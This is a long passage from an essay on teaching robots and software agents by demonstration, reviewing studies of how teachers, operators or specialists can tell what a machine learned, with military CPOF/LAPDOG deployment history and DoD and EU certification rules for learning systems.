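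OpenAI advises users to explain their goal and any inputs that will vary before recording. Afterward they should add preferences that the recording couldn't reveal, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. This is sensible because one recording leaves all of these open. Suppose a clerk records herself paying a small invoice, and her office requires a manager's approval for large ones. The draft may perfectly describe everything she did but never mention approval. She has to notice this omission, which is probably harder than noticing an error in what the draft does include.

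Narration, as in Anthropic's "Teach Claude a skill," can help. Lau and colleagues earlier suggested something similar for SMARTedit after noticing that people naturally describe what they are doing. If a user said "searching," the software could give more weight to rules that search for a word, which would help it choose between rules that fit the demonstration equally well.

The new skills are less like programs than CoScripter's scripts were. Codex uses the text as context and completes the task with whatever tools are available at the time, including computer and browser control. This flexibility may let it cope with a renamed button that would have stopped CoScripter. But the user has approved instructions for the agent rather than a fixed sequence of actions, and she can't tell from the file how closely the agent follows them.

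### When the policy is a neural network

Robot arms and vehicles that learn from demonstration usually use a neural network as their policy, so the operator has no steps to read. An operator who has taught a vision-language-action model is in the same position as Sheepdog's administrators, who had to run a procedure to learn what it did. Supporters of readable programs reply that readable text can determine what the policy takes into account, and the network can learn the rest in training.

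Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, built a system of this kind for a car racing game. The user drives the car to give demonstrations and adds instructions in her own words, such as "slow down before turns." A language model turns the instructions into a structure that determines which features the policy uses and how it combines them. Training then adjusts the numbers in that structure to fit the demonstrations. In one example, the steering command is

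$$\text{steer} = w_1 x + w_2 \theta + w_3 c$$

where $x$ is how far the road ahead lies to one side, $\theta$ is the road's direction relative to the car and $c$ is the car's current heading. The demonstrations determine the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$.

A structure like this can rule out some shortcuts. If no part of a policy takes cones as an input, directly or indirectly, the policy can't learn to stop for cones, however many appear in the demonstrations.

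Zhu and colleagues compared InterPReT with an ordinary neural network that learned from demonstrations alone. Each system had 17 users, and 29 of the 34 had little or no experience developing AI. From a normal start on the training track, both groups' cars averaged around 50 on the study's measure of speed. On ten new tracks, InterPReT's cars were about 8 points faster, even though their teachers had supplied 44% less demonstration data.

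InterPReT's users could inspect only part of what their cars had learned. They saw an English summary of the policy's structure and some of its constants, such as a target speed of 25 near a sharp corner and 85 when no corner was near. One participant borrowed the summary's term for a sharp corner, "border," for a new instruction about when to accelerate, and the language model wrote that condition into the policy. Supporters of readable programs hope for this kind of result, in which a user reads a rule and changes it without having to write code.

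However, the language model writes the summary before training sets the weights. The user can learn from the summary that the policy considers the car's position on the road, but not that training has reduced the weight on that feature to almost nothing. She has to watch the car drive to find that out.

Zhu and colleagues asked users how well they expected their cars to perform on new tracks, but didn't test whether users understood the summaries or could predict what the cars would do. InterPReT's users gave an average rating of 4.5 and the others 3.9. The difference was not significant, although InterPReT's cars did perform better on those tracks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users couldn't identify what made their policies work on other tracks. Groups of 17 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but there is no sign that users learned from the summary how their cars would behave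 on new tracks.

The racing game also made the readable part easier to build, because it supplied quantities such as speed and road position directly. A real-world robot has camera images, and Zhu and colleagues expect that other models would first have to convert these into named features. The vehicle's rule might be "if a barrier is ahead, stop," while a neural network trained on the 20 original stops decides what counts as a barrier. If that network has learned to recognize cones, the operator will read a correct rule, but the vehicle will still drive into a barrier without cones. CoScripter's Health link failed in the same way, because the correct words were attached to the wrong thing.

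Supporters can fairly answer that the text has narrowed her search. She knows the vehicle is meant to stop at whatever it classifies as a barrier, so she can focus on testing that classification. But she still has to think of showing it a barrier without a cone.

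## The view that the robot must show the teacher what it has learned

An operator who doesn't suspect that the cones matter has no reason to set up a barrier without one, whether she is watching the vehicle or reading its program. Some researchers think she shouldn't have to work out what to test. The vehicle's computer holds the policy, which she can only guess at, so software could pick out the situations that would surprise her or show her where the policy is uncertain.

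On this view, teachers go wrong mainly because they can't see what the robot has learned. Someone training a new colleague sees him frown, nod or reach for the wrong tool, and adjusts the next example. A robot arm recording a demonstration gives no such signs, so its teacher has to choose the next example and decide when to stop without knowing what the robot learned from the last one. If that is the problem, more careful teachers won't solve it, but a robot that shows what it has learned so far might.

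### Showing the expected action during the lesson

A robot can give these signs without interrupting the lesson, as Huang, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019). Whenever the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot signals where it expects her to put it. If it signals the wrong bin, she can see that it still needs to learn where that object goes.

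The robot keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, which gives a probability to each set of reward weights $\theta$ that it considers. When the teacher takes action $a$ in situation $s$, it updates this belief:

$$b'(\theta) \propto p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $p(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a person with weights $\theta$ would take that action. The robot assumes that people usually, but not always, choose actions that score well. To predict her next action, it averages over everything it still considers possible:

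$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \int p(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Suppose there are three bins and the robot considers only two rules. It starts out 90% sure that objects go in the nearest bin and 10% sure that they go in the bin with the same shape. It assumes that a person following either rule picks that rule's bin 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The teacher puts an object in the bin with its shape, which isn't the nearest. The nearest-bin rule now has weight $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the shape rule $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, which give probabilities of 53% and 47%. If she picks up another object of this kind, the robot still looks at the nearest bin, so she knows that one example wasn't enough. After a second example, the shape rule has 88% and the robot looks at the bin with the same shape.

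Huang and colleagues had 87 people teach a virtual learner online to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught once without feedback and then once with it. Some learners started with no preference among the rules, some strongly favored the nearest bin, and some lacked any feature for shape, so they could never learn the outer-ring rule. Afterward, the teachers rated how well the learner had learned each rule, and Huang and colleagues compared these ratings with the learner's actual performance.

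Feedback narrowed the gap between what teachers thought the learner had learned and what it had actually learned, in the conditions where that gap had been large. When the learner started with no preference, teachers became more confident that it had learned both rules, which it had. When the learner lacked the shape feature, teachers became more aware that it had not learned the outer-ring rule. Feedback also led teachers to give more outer-ring examples to learners that favored the nearest bin, and these learners ended up sorting better.

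When learners lacked the shape feature, their teachers gave more examples with feedback than without it, because they kept trying to teach the outer-ring rule until they saw that it was impossible. An operator in the same position might spend a long time teaching a robot that needs an engineer.

Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the round with feedback always came second. Huang and colleagues chose this order because a teacher who had already seen the feedback would know how the learner worked, and they gave everyone a practice task first. Their measure comes closest to testing whether teachers can name the rule, but the task was easier than that. The teachers had both rules in front of them and only had to judge whether the learner had learned each one, without having to come up with a rule like "stop at cones" themselves.

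### When the teacher misreads the signal

In a second study, 17 university students taught the same task to a PR2, a two-armed robot that turned its head toward the bin it expected. The robot initially favored the nearest bin. Huang and colleagues didn't explain the gaze, because they wanted to know whether people would understand it naturally. Nine students understood it. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or was nodding to acknowledge the lesson.

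The nine who understood taught the robot better when it used its gaze, and their estimates became more accurate for the inner-ring rule but not for the outer-ring rule. The other eight showed none of these gains, but they also said it was easier in the round with gaze to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Practice may again explain some of this, but it suggests that a signal can make teachers more confident without making them better informed.

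The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less sure of its prediction, but almost nobody noticed. Explaining both signals beforehand would be an easy fix, and Huang and colleagues suggest testing an explanation of the gaze.

Even a signal that everyone understands can expose a wrong rule only when the right and wrong rules would lead the robot to act differently. This was the case for an outer-ring object whose nearest bin had a different shape. It never happens on a training ground with a cone at every barrier, so a signal like this would help the operator there no more than a headset preview of the vehicle's plan.

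### Displaying the robot's plan

A screen can show what a robot has learned more explicitly than a turn of the robot's head can. In the case study for *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The arm had some training from a few expert examples but still made mistakes, which participants corrected using HG-DAgger. In one version, participants could see only the arm's movements. In another, a screen marked the points the arm had learned to reach, in green where its confidence was high and red where it was low. In the third, participants saw the markers through an augmented reality headset, and a wristband squeezed their wrist when the arm neared a point where its confidence was low.

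Without a display, people misread which chair leg the arm was working on in 35% of trials. One participant saw it reach for the leftmost leg and "corrected" it toward the rightmost. Nobody misread the leg when using the headset or the screen. The arm also learned to place the legs more accurately with either display, especially the headset, although several participants found the headset heavy and preferred the screen.

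This measured prediction only narrowly, because the display marked where the arm was going next and participants could read the answer from it. The display helps someone about to make a correction, but reading it correctly doesn't show that she could predict what the arm would do with a different chair. The red markers also relied on disagreement between networks, so they miss shortcuts just as HG-DAgger's measure of doubt does.

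Some researchers ask teachers directly whether they understand what the robot has learned. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025), participants taught a robot to sand boxes, then rated how clear it was to them what task model the robot had learned and when to stop demonstrating. The ratings differed significantly between interfaces. These questions cover both naming the rule and knowing when the robot is ready, but they measure only how well people felt they understood. There is reason to be cautious about such ratings, since people can misread a robot, as the eight students did with the PR2's gaze.

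### Questions that inform both sides

A robot can also learn by asking questions, an approach Army researchers have tried as well. Typically, it shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer. Designers usually have the robot choose the question it expects to learn the most from. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that questions chosen this way can mislead the person answering.

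Their example is a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a path that stays too high to stack them. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer. But the person sees two paths that differ in both height and stacking, and concludes that the robot is confused about both.

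A question chosen only to reveal what the robot knows has the opposite problem. Both paths could stack the dishes, with one starting low and ending high and the other starting high and ending low. The person can see that height is the open question, but the paths have the same average height, so her choice teaches the robot nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine the two aims:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; I(\theta^*; q \mid Q, b_R) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

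The first term is the information that the answer $q$ to question $Q$ should give the robot about the person's true preferences $\theta^*$, given its current belief $b_R$. In the second term, $z^*$ summarizes what the robot has learned as an average and a spread for each feature of the paths it might take. For the dishes, the spread is zero for stacking and large for height. $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that a person who has seen the recent questions would assign to this summary. To calculate this probability, the robot assumes that people think it is uncertain about features that differ between the paths and sure about features that stay the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to revealing what the robot has learned.

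With the dishes, the combined rule might compare two paths that both stack them correctly, one that stays low and one that starts high and then comes down. As the robot learns more, each further answer adds less information, so its questions gradually become displays of what it has learned.

Habibian and colleagues first tested their assumption about people in an online survey. Fifty participants watched questions chosen only to reveal the robot's learning, and they correctly distinguished the preferences it had learned from those it was unsure about.

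They then had ten people teach a real arm under both the informative and the combined schemes. In a sorting task, they secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, participants were undecided about every preference, including the two the arm had learned. With the combined questions, they recognized that it had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to take. This is good evidence that the right questions can help teachers notice a gap they haven't been told about. As with the ratings of the sorting rules, though, participants had to pick the gap from a short list.

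In a dish-stacking task, the same ten people judged when the robot was ready to work alone, which is the ability an operator needs most. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. Purely informative questions led people to hold it back even after it had learned, and they answered all 12 without ever releasing it. With the combined questions, they released it after about six, consistently after it had learned their preferences. The study is weaker evidence on whether people can spot a robot that hasn't learned, because every robot in this task soon learned what its teacher wanted. A fairer test would include some robots that never learned.

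### Telling the teacher what is missing

A robot that can identify its own uncertainty could state it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for this uncertainty in the teacher's demonstrations. If she keeps a cup upright every time but passes a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it. Their robot compares the variation in each feature with simulated demonstrations in which that feature did or didn't matter. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations.

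In one user study, 12 people guided a real arm carrying a mug. Participants knew all four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay low, and avoid both the laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, they either got no guidance, watched the arm carry out what it had learned, or heard it name the feature it was unsure about. Those who watched the arm often misidentified the missing feature. Those who heard the arm name the feature overwhelmingly said they had emphasized it in their demonstrations.

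This result is a serious problem for the view that watching is enough, because participants often misidentified what was wrong, even with only four possibilities to consider. But the robot's statement was always correct by design, so participants didn't have to diagnose anything themselves, and the study doesn't show how they would cope with a robot that named the wrong feature. The participants also hadn't given the original demonstrations that left the gap.

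The new demonstrations improved the learned reward function only when they followed the explanation, but most of that benefit came from the learning algorithm, which gave the named feature extra weight in those demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the arm, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said that seeing the path the robot rated best made its flaws easier to spot and correct.

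The method would probably not catch the problem with the cones. If each cone stands right beside its barrier, the vehicle's distance from the cone varies as little from stop to stop as its distance from the barrier. Both features would look well taught, so the vehicle would not ask about either.

### Example runs that rule out wrong guesses

Another approach is to leave the teaching unchanged and give the operator a summary of the trained robot's behavior. Software selects the few test runs from which she can learn the most about the robot's reward function, rather than showing her random ones.

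The selection relies on the behavior equivalence class, which Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. A single run has such a class too. If the robot chose one path over another, the chosen path must score at least as well:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\left(\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\right) \ge 0$$

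Here $\mathbf{w}$ contains the reward weights, and each $\mu$ is the amount of each feature a path collects, usually with later steps counting less. The inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, a half-space. Each further run can cut away more, leaving only the reward functions that fit all the runs so far.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use a delivery robot that dislikes both mud and extra moves. In one run, it makes a detour of two moves to avoid a patch of mud. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the detour has two more moves and one less patch of mud than the direct path, so

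$$2w_{\text{move}} - w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$$

If each move has a penalty of 1, so that $w_{\text{move}} = -1$, the penalty for mud must be at least 2. If the robot crosses one patch of mud in a second run instead of making a detour of four moves, the penalty for mud can be at most 4. The viewer doesn't need to know that the true penalty is 3. On a grid, going around always adds an even number of moves, so any penalty strictly between 2 and 4 leads to the same choices about a single patch.

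Some runs reveal much more than others. In Brown and Niekum's example, a robot on a six-cell grid avoids a gray cell. One run is also consistent with the robot disliking gray and white cells equally. A run of the same policy from the top right corner rules this out and leaves exactly the reward functions that produce the whole policy. Their algorithm lists all the half-spaces (constraints on the reward function) that define the policy, then repeatedly picks the run that covers the most remaining ones.

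The best argument for the view is that a summary could show operators a failure they hadn't thought to look for. The same arithmetic illustrates this for the operator at the barriers. Suppose the vehicle's reward for stopping is $-1$, plus $w_B$ if there is a barrier ahead and $w_C$ if there is a cone. A stop at a barrier with a cone implies only that $w_B + w_C \ge 1$. Both the barrier rule ($w_B = 2$, $w_C = 0$) and the cone rule ($w_B = 0$, $w_C = 2$) satisfy this, and 20 more such stops would give the same inequality. A simulated run in which the vehicle drives into a bare barrier implies that $w_B \le 1$, which rules out the barrier rule. An algorithm that looks for the most revealing runs would select this one, and the operator would see it even if they had never thought about cones.

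### Do people learn from the runs?

People may not draw the conclusions that follow from the inequalities. In earlier work, Lee and colleagues found that well-chosen runs helped people with the later parts of a robot's policy but made them worse at the earlier parts, perhaps because the lesson moved on too quickly. So they added tests in which the viewer predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If she gets it wrong, she sees the right answer, a simpler run aimed at her mistake and then another test. The program models what she may believe as many candidate sets of weights, and it lowers the probability of those that conflict with the runs she has seen or are unlikely given her answers.

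In one study, 206 people recruited online learned two simulated policies, then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts for each. Each prediction was scored by its regret, the reward lost compared with the robot's actual best path. People who got tests and remedial runs had an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.42 for those who only saw preselected runs. Both groups had the same median number of interactions. Most of the benefit came from the harder policy, in which the robot had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching.

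This is the clearest evidence that people can be taught how a robot will behave, and it measures whether they can predict the robot's behavior in new cases, not just read its next move off a screen. But the group that predicted better didn't rate their understanding any higher, so an operator who relies on her own sense of understanding may stop too early or continue too long.

Narayan (2025), *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, is a Carnegie Mellon thesis dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026. It tried a technique from mathematics classes, where students explain and correct a wrong solution. One group saw a wrong path for the robot, based on common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, then explained the error and supplied the right path. A second group predicted the path and explained their reasoning, and a third only predicted it. All three groups watched the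 same example runs.

Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan found no significant differences between the groups on either test. The average number of correct predictions rose slightly by the second test in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the third, but that difference wasn't significant either. With 12 to 14 people per group at the start, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

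The written explanations are more useful here. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about what the robot gained or lost from each feature, as the half-space method assumes people do. These 15 predicted better than most of the others. Only two people mainly copied earlier runs.

None of the participants in Lee and colleagues' study or Narayan's had taught the robot. They had no expectations of it, and the researchers had disguised mud and other features as plain colored shapes so that nobody could guess their meaning. But an operator who has just driven 20 careful stops has a strong idea of what the vehicle learned. A surprising run might quickly correct that idea, or she might dismiss the run as a glitch. We can't tell from newcomers' prediction scores which is more likely.

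### Features that nobody listed

Nearly all of these methods start from a list of features that may affect the robot's choices. Lee and colleagues told participants what was on the list. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise assumes that the person knows everything about the task except the weights. If an engineer put cones on the vehicle's list, the operator would already know that cones might matter and would only have to work out how much.

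In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an ideal teacher could work out from the feedback which feature a learner lacked, but only because the correct explanation was on the list it considered. Real teachers have to come up with the possible explanations themselves.

Supporters can reply that a long list adds little work, since software can check features that no operator would bother to test. But it also produces pointless questions. To avoid them, Merker and colleagues had a language model remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as a fork on the table. This worked well in simulation, where the removed features didn't matter to the demonstrator. But a shortcut is also irrelevant to the task, so the same filter could remove the cones before the vehicle could ask the operator about them.

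A vision-language-action model has no such list, but designers can still display its next movement, as in the chair study. They need heat maps or other methods for explaining neural networks to find out which parts of a scene the model responds to.

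## The view that trained specialists should approve what was learned

On this view, a field operator can teach the robot, but someone with training in finding faults in learned behavior, and enough time to look for them, should make the final check before it goes into use. The checker has to interpret example runs, uncertainty markers and heat maps, and a field operator may be tired, busy and new to the equipment.

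Supporters can favor specialist approval and still think that operators are careful. The operator at the barriers drove perfectly, but she would probably overlook the cones again when she tested the vehicle. Many companies have a second person check large payments for a similar reason. A specialist who has seen other robots pick up irrelevant cues would know to ask what else stood next to the barriers.

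The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives another reason for specialist approval. When a machine acts without continuous human control, its user can no longer keep it safe from moment to moment, so more of the responsibility falls on the people who design, develop and test it. An operator's confidence is a poor substitute for that work. For example, the students who misread the PR2 robot's gaze still found it easier to tell when to stop teaching.

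The U.S. Army faced this choice in 2010, when it put learning from demonstration into software that soldiers were using in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Turning one demonstration into a procedure

*Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes adding a learning system to the Command Post of the Future (CPOF), map-based software for planning and following military operations. Staff at hundreds of command posts used CPOF every day. They could arrange it almost any way they liked, but it had few built-in processes, so routine jobs took many clicks. After an event such as the downing of an aircraft, staff would make a storyboard, a page with a map, the main facts and recommended actions. Just laying out the empty page could take many minutes.

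The learning system, LAPDOG, came from a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. LAPDOG records a user's actions and treats each one as a step with inputs and outputs, where the output of one step can be the input of a later one. It then replaces the specific items in the recording with variables.

Suppose an officer looks up Monday's incident reports, finds three, and copies the times of the first and last into a summary. Myers and colleagues give an abstract example of the same form.

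| What the officer did | What LAPDOG could store |
|---|---|
| Chose Monday | Choose a day, $X$ |
| Looked up Monday's reports and got reports 1, 2 and 3 | Look up the reports for $X$ and call the list $Z$ |
| Copied the time of report 1 | Copy the time of the first item in $Z$ |
| Copied the time of report 3 | Copy the time of the last item in $Z$ |

The procedure now works for Tuesday too. But "the last item" is a guess, because "the third item" fits Monday's recording just as well. The officer would see a difference only on a day with more or fewer than three reports.

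LAPDOG also looks for repeated sequences and turns them into loops. If each letter stands for an action, it can make this change:

$$ABCDBCDBCDE \;\rightarrow\; A\,(BCD)^{*}\,E$$

The star means that the steps $BCD$ repeat for each item in a collection. An officer who labels three units on a map with the same three actions each time could get a procedure that labels every unit on a list.

When an officer types a message based on an incident report, CPOF records the text but not where the information came from. LAPDOG can infer that parts of the message came from particular fields of the report, and it builds a template that fills in those parts automatically next time.

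More demonstrations would settle many of these guesses, but users were generally unwilling to give them, so one demonstration became the norm, although Myers and colleagues hadn't designed LAPDOG for that. LAPDOG chooses among the possible procedures using fixed preferences. For example, it ranks taking information from an earlier step above requesting it from the user, and a loop above a long list of steps. These defaults are sensible, but they come from LAPDOG's designers, not the officer's demonstration. Someone still has to check whether they match what she meant, and Myers and colleagues found that users had trouble understanding loops.

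### From Fort Irwin to Iraq and Afghanistan

*Learning By Demonstration to Support Military Planning and Decision Making* (Garvey, Gervasio and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Army first evaluated a prototype in a December 2008 exercise. Users were enthusiastic, and the Army recommended building the learning system into CPOF.

In May 2010 it ran a second assessment before deciding whether to deploy. The assessment took place during a unit's three weeks at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where experienced observers watched the unit carry out a realistic mission. The unit's version of CPOF included the learning technology and a library of procedures the unit had helped develop. The soldiers could use these as much or as little as they wanted.

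Soldiers and observers answered questionnaires about how usable the technology was and whether it made the unit more effective. From their answers, the Army concluded that the technology had significantly improved work with CPOF and had sometimes reduced hours of work to minutes, and it decided to go ahead.

This is reasonable evidence that soldiers found the procedures useful, though a unit that helped build the library might be inclined to like it. It doesn't show that they could recognize a procedure that had learned the wrong rule. A soldier who got a correct summary on Monday would have had good reason to rate the procedure well, even if it always copied the third report.

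Starting in late summer 2010, a team spent about six months upgrading CPOF installations, first in Iraq and then in Afghanistan. It stayed two to five weeks at each to teach classes, install the new version and help people individually. One unit gave the team a standing ovation after a demonstration, while another, about to go home, had little interest in taking a risk on new tools. The storyboard procedure spread by word of mouth. It took only a few clicks and produced pages that looked like the ones soldiers already made by hand.

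### Who was allowed to teach

By the time of the deployment, CPOF could start procedures automatically at a set time, when data changed, or when something changed in an area of the map. Hundreds could run at once, so a badly taught procedure might do damage many times before anyone noticed. Myers and colleagues worried that users could teach and run procedures that compromised critical data or interfered with the system.

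Myers and colleagues also doubted that training would solve the problem. Soldiers kept rotating in and out, and as a group they never became skilled enough to fully understand CPOF and its new learning tools. Many had learned CPOF mainly from colleagues on the job, which the researchers said rarely gives people a mental model "sufficient to understand the consequences of end-user programming."

They therefore decided to let ordinary users run any procedure in the library but not teach new ones or change existing ones. Only a small team of library builders, made up of field support staff and trainers, could do that. The library builders were easier to train and more comfortable with programming concepts, but most weren't professional software engineers, so a specialist in this sense doesn't need a degree in machine learning.

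Myers and colleagues say this decision was difficult because they wanted all CPOF users to have the learning technology. They based it on months of work with soldiers, so their judgment is worth taking seriously. But they didn't compare procedures taught by soldiers with procedures taught by library builders, so nobody knows how many faults the restriction prevented.

The Army's arrangement was also stricter than this view requires, because the library builders did the teaching as well as the checking. The Army could instead have let a soldier who knew the job demonstrate a procedure, and had a builder approve it before anyone else used it.

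### What the restriction cost

Units could ask for changes to the library and received them in days to weeks. Myers and colleagues compare this with CPOF's usual 18-month software release cycle and report that the faster service caused tremendous excitement.

By that standard, the restriction did little harm, though a soldier who could teach CPOF directly might have had her new procedure the same day, since LAPDOG needed only one demonstration. Waiting a week for a new storyboard layout is annoying, but waiting that long for permission to take a robot across a river could make the robot useless for the mission. The Army's rehearsal scenario would avoid that delay.

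Myers and colleagues planned to let all users teach in later releases, once they had added safeguards. CPOF would check permissions and data types to identify procedures that were likely to fail. It would also check for loops with extremely many repetitions, which could mean that someone had applied a procedure to the wrong thing.

These checks would help against crashes and runaway loops, but they wouldn't catch the procedure that copies the third report on a day with five reports, because the third report is valid data and copying it is permitted.

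The interactive editor that Myers and colleagues had already built for the next release had a better chance of catching it. Users would see the steps of a learned procedure and could change them without giving another demonstration. When the developers recorded every small change to CPOF's data, the procedures were long and hard to understand, so they had to add software that translated these changes into actions people would recognize, such as centering a map. Spaulding, Blythe and colleagues put related tools into a command-and-control system and likewise concluded, in *From Geek to Sleek* (2009), that designers need to help users understand and edit long procedures.

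The people who restricted teaching in CPOF saw the restriction as temporary. They expected that readable procedures and automatic checks would eventually make it safe to trust ordinary users, so their position is close to the view that teachers can judge what they can read.

### Approving a machine that keeps learning

Procedures in CPOF's library stayed the same until a builder changed them, so a builder who had checked one knew what users were running. Approval is harder when a robot keeps learning. Suppose a vehicle retrains every night on the day's corrections and a review takes two weeks. By the time the reviewers finish, the vehicle's software is 14 versions ahead of the version they approved. The vehicle must either stop learning during the review or operate with behavior nobody has approved.

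In *AI Principles*, its 2019 recommendations to the Pentagon, the Defense Innovation Board gave an early warning, later quoted by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, that "challenges remain for continual certification" of systems that learn over their lifetime. It is hard to keep establishing that these systems haven't learned behavior outside their intended use. The warning was only advice, but the Pentagon has since adopted rules that address part of the problem.

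The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the main rules for weapons. It requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in) and may have to test the weapon's behavior in each one.

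Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. If a weapon's algorithms, missions or surroundings later differ substantially from what the officials approved, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases. The directive requires training so that operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, but it doesn't make them responsible for approving the weapon.

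Treating new surroundings as a possible reason for a new review makes sense, because a shortcut may cause no trouble until the machine is moved. But the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as a supply vehicle, or to office software like CPOF.

The Department of Defense's testing manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers a wider range of military systems, requires testing to continue while a system is in service. Testers must also describe any behavior that emerges as the system learns from new data. According to the manual, training on the same data more than once can produce different models. Approval of one trained vehicle might therefore not apply to another trained on the same demonstrations.

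The manual's requirements for test data are particularly useful against shortcuts. Testers need an independent set that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions, and stays hidden from the developers. If they collect pictures of barriers from working depots, some will probably show barriers without cones, even if no tester has thought about cones.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, as in behavior cloning. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing methods for them mature, so it does not cover a robot that starts from demonstrations and then improves through trial and error.

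U.S. policy was still changing in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for yearly reviews after that. It also gave the National Security Agency and the intelligence chief's office 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing.

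The deadline for the new directive passed on September 3, but on September 23 Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as current policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on two draft defense bills in Congress, one of which would also require the Pentagon to update the directive. It was uncertain whether the Senate's proposed rules would become law.

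The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Manufacturers of most machines can assess for themselves whether their products meet the requirements, but an independent body has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour." The manufacturer also has to consider foreseeable hazards from the way the machine's behavior is meant to develop after sale.

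Someone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan, and makes it more dangerous, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that teaches a robot a task the manufacturer didn't foresee might fall under this rule. But the required independent assessment covers safety functions, so it wouldn't detect a robot that reliably and safely puts parts in the wrong slot.

Even with good rules, reviewers may not be able to keep up. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a military AI system can take longer than developing its next version, and that small changes to the training data can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to trace. If review begins only when the system is ready for deployment, a fault may force the developers to redo every version they have built on it. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that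 review runs alongside development. This would give specialists more time to find faults, though a robot that retrains in the field could still change faster than they can review it.

### What specialists may miss

Critics of this view reply that an operator knows things about the job that a specialist doesn't. For example, a clerk who reads the step "copy the third line" knows that some invoices have their total on the fifth line, while a software specialist who has seen only the recorded invoices may find nothing wrong with the step.

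CPOF had a similar problem when procedures moved between units. Each unit had its own table of significant events, and a procedure taught in one unit referred to that unit's table. Someone had to redirect these references before another unit could use the procedure. Myers and colleagues found that for complex procedures, this required deep knowledge of both what the author intended and how the new unit had set up its data, so they left the work to human experts.

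Experts can also build one group's habits into a procedure meant for everyone. Few units adopted a complex set of procedures for managing reports of significant events. Myers and colleagues suspect that they had tailored it too closely to the unit they worked with before deployment. The need for everyone involved in reporting to switch at once may also have discouraged adoption.

A specialist who tests the vehicle on the original training ground will see it stop at every barrier, so she may miss the same fault as the operator. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that AI components whose workings people can't inspect have unknown performance in untested scenarios. According to another of the department's publications, no theory of machine learning lets testers work out how a system will behave between the situations they have tried. A specialist's training can help her choose better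 tests, but she can't tell what the vehicle learned by inspecting its neural network, and approval may take more test runs than she has time for.

A second check helps more when the operator and the specialist make different mistakes. Suppose operators miss 40% of faulty robots and specialists miss 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$ of faulty robots get past both. If specialists miss only robots that operators also miss, 30% get past both, and the operator's check adds nothing to the specialist's.

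A specialist who relies on the operator's recordings and her description of the task is more likely to share her blind spots. Visiting the depot would help, especially with someone who works there and knows which barriers look different. The team that brought LAPDOG to Iraq and Afghanistan did something like this when it asked units how they worked before adapting the library for each one, then refined the procedures with the commanders and CPOF operators who would use them.

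## Does success on familiar tasks show that the robot learned the right thing?

The operator or specialist who gives final approval has usually watched the robot succeed many times. Those successes show that the robot can do the job in the conditions observed, but they may show nothing about which rule it follows.

Suppose the operator at the barriers thinks her vehicle is three times as likely to have learned the barrier rule as the cone rule. She then watches it make $n$ correct stops. Bayes' rule gives the odds she should believe in afterward:

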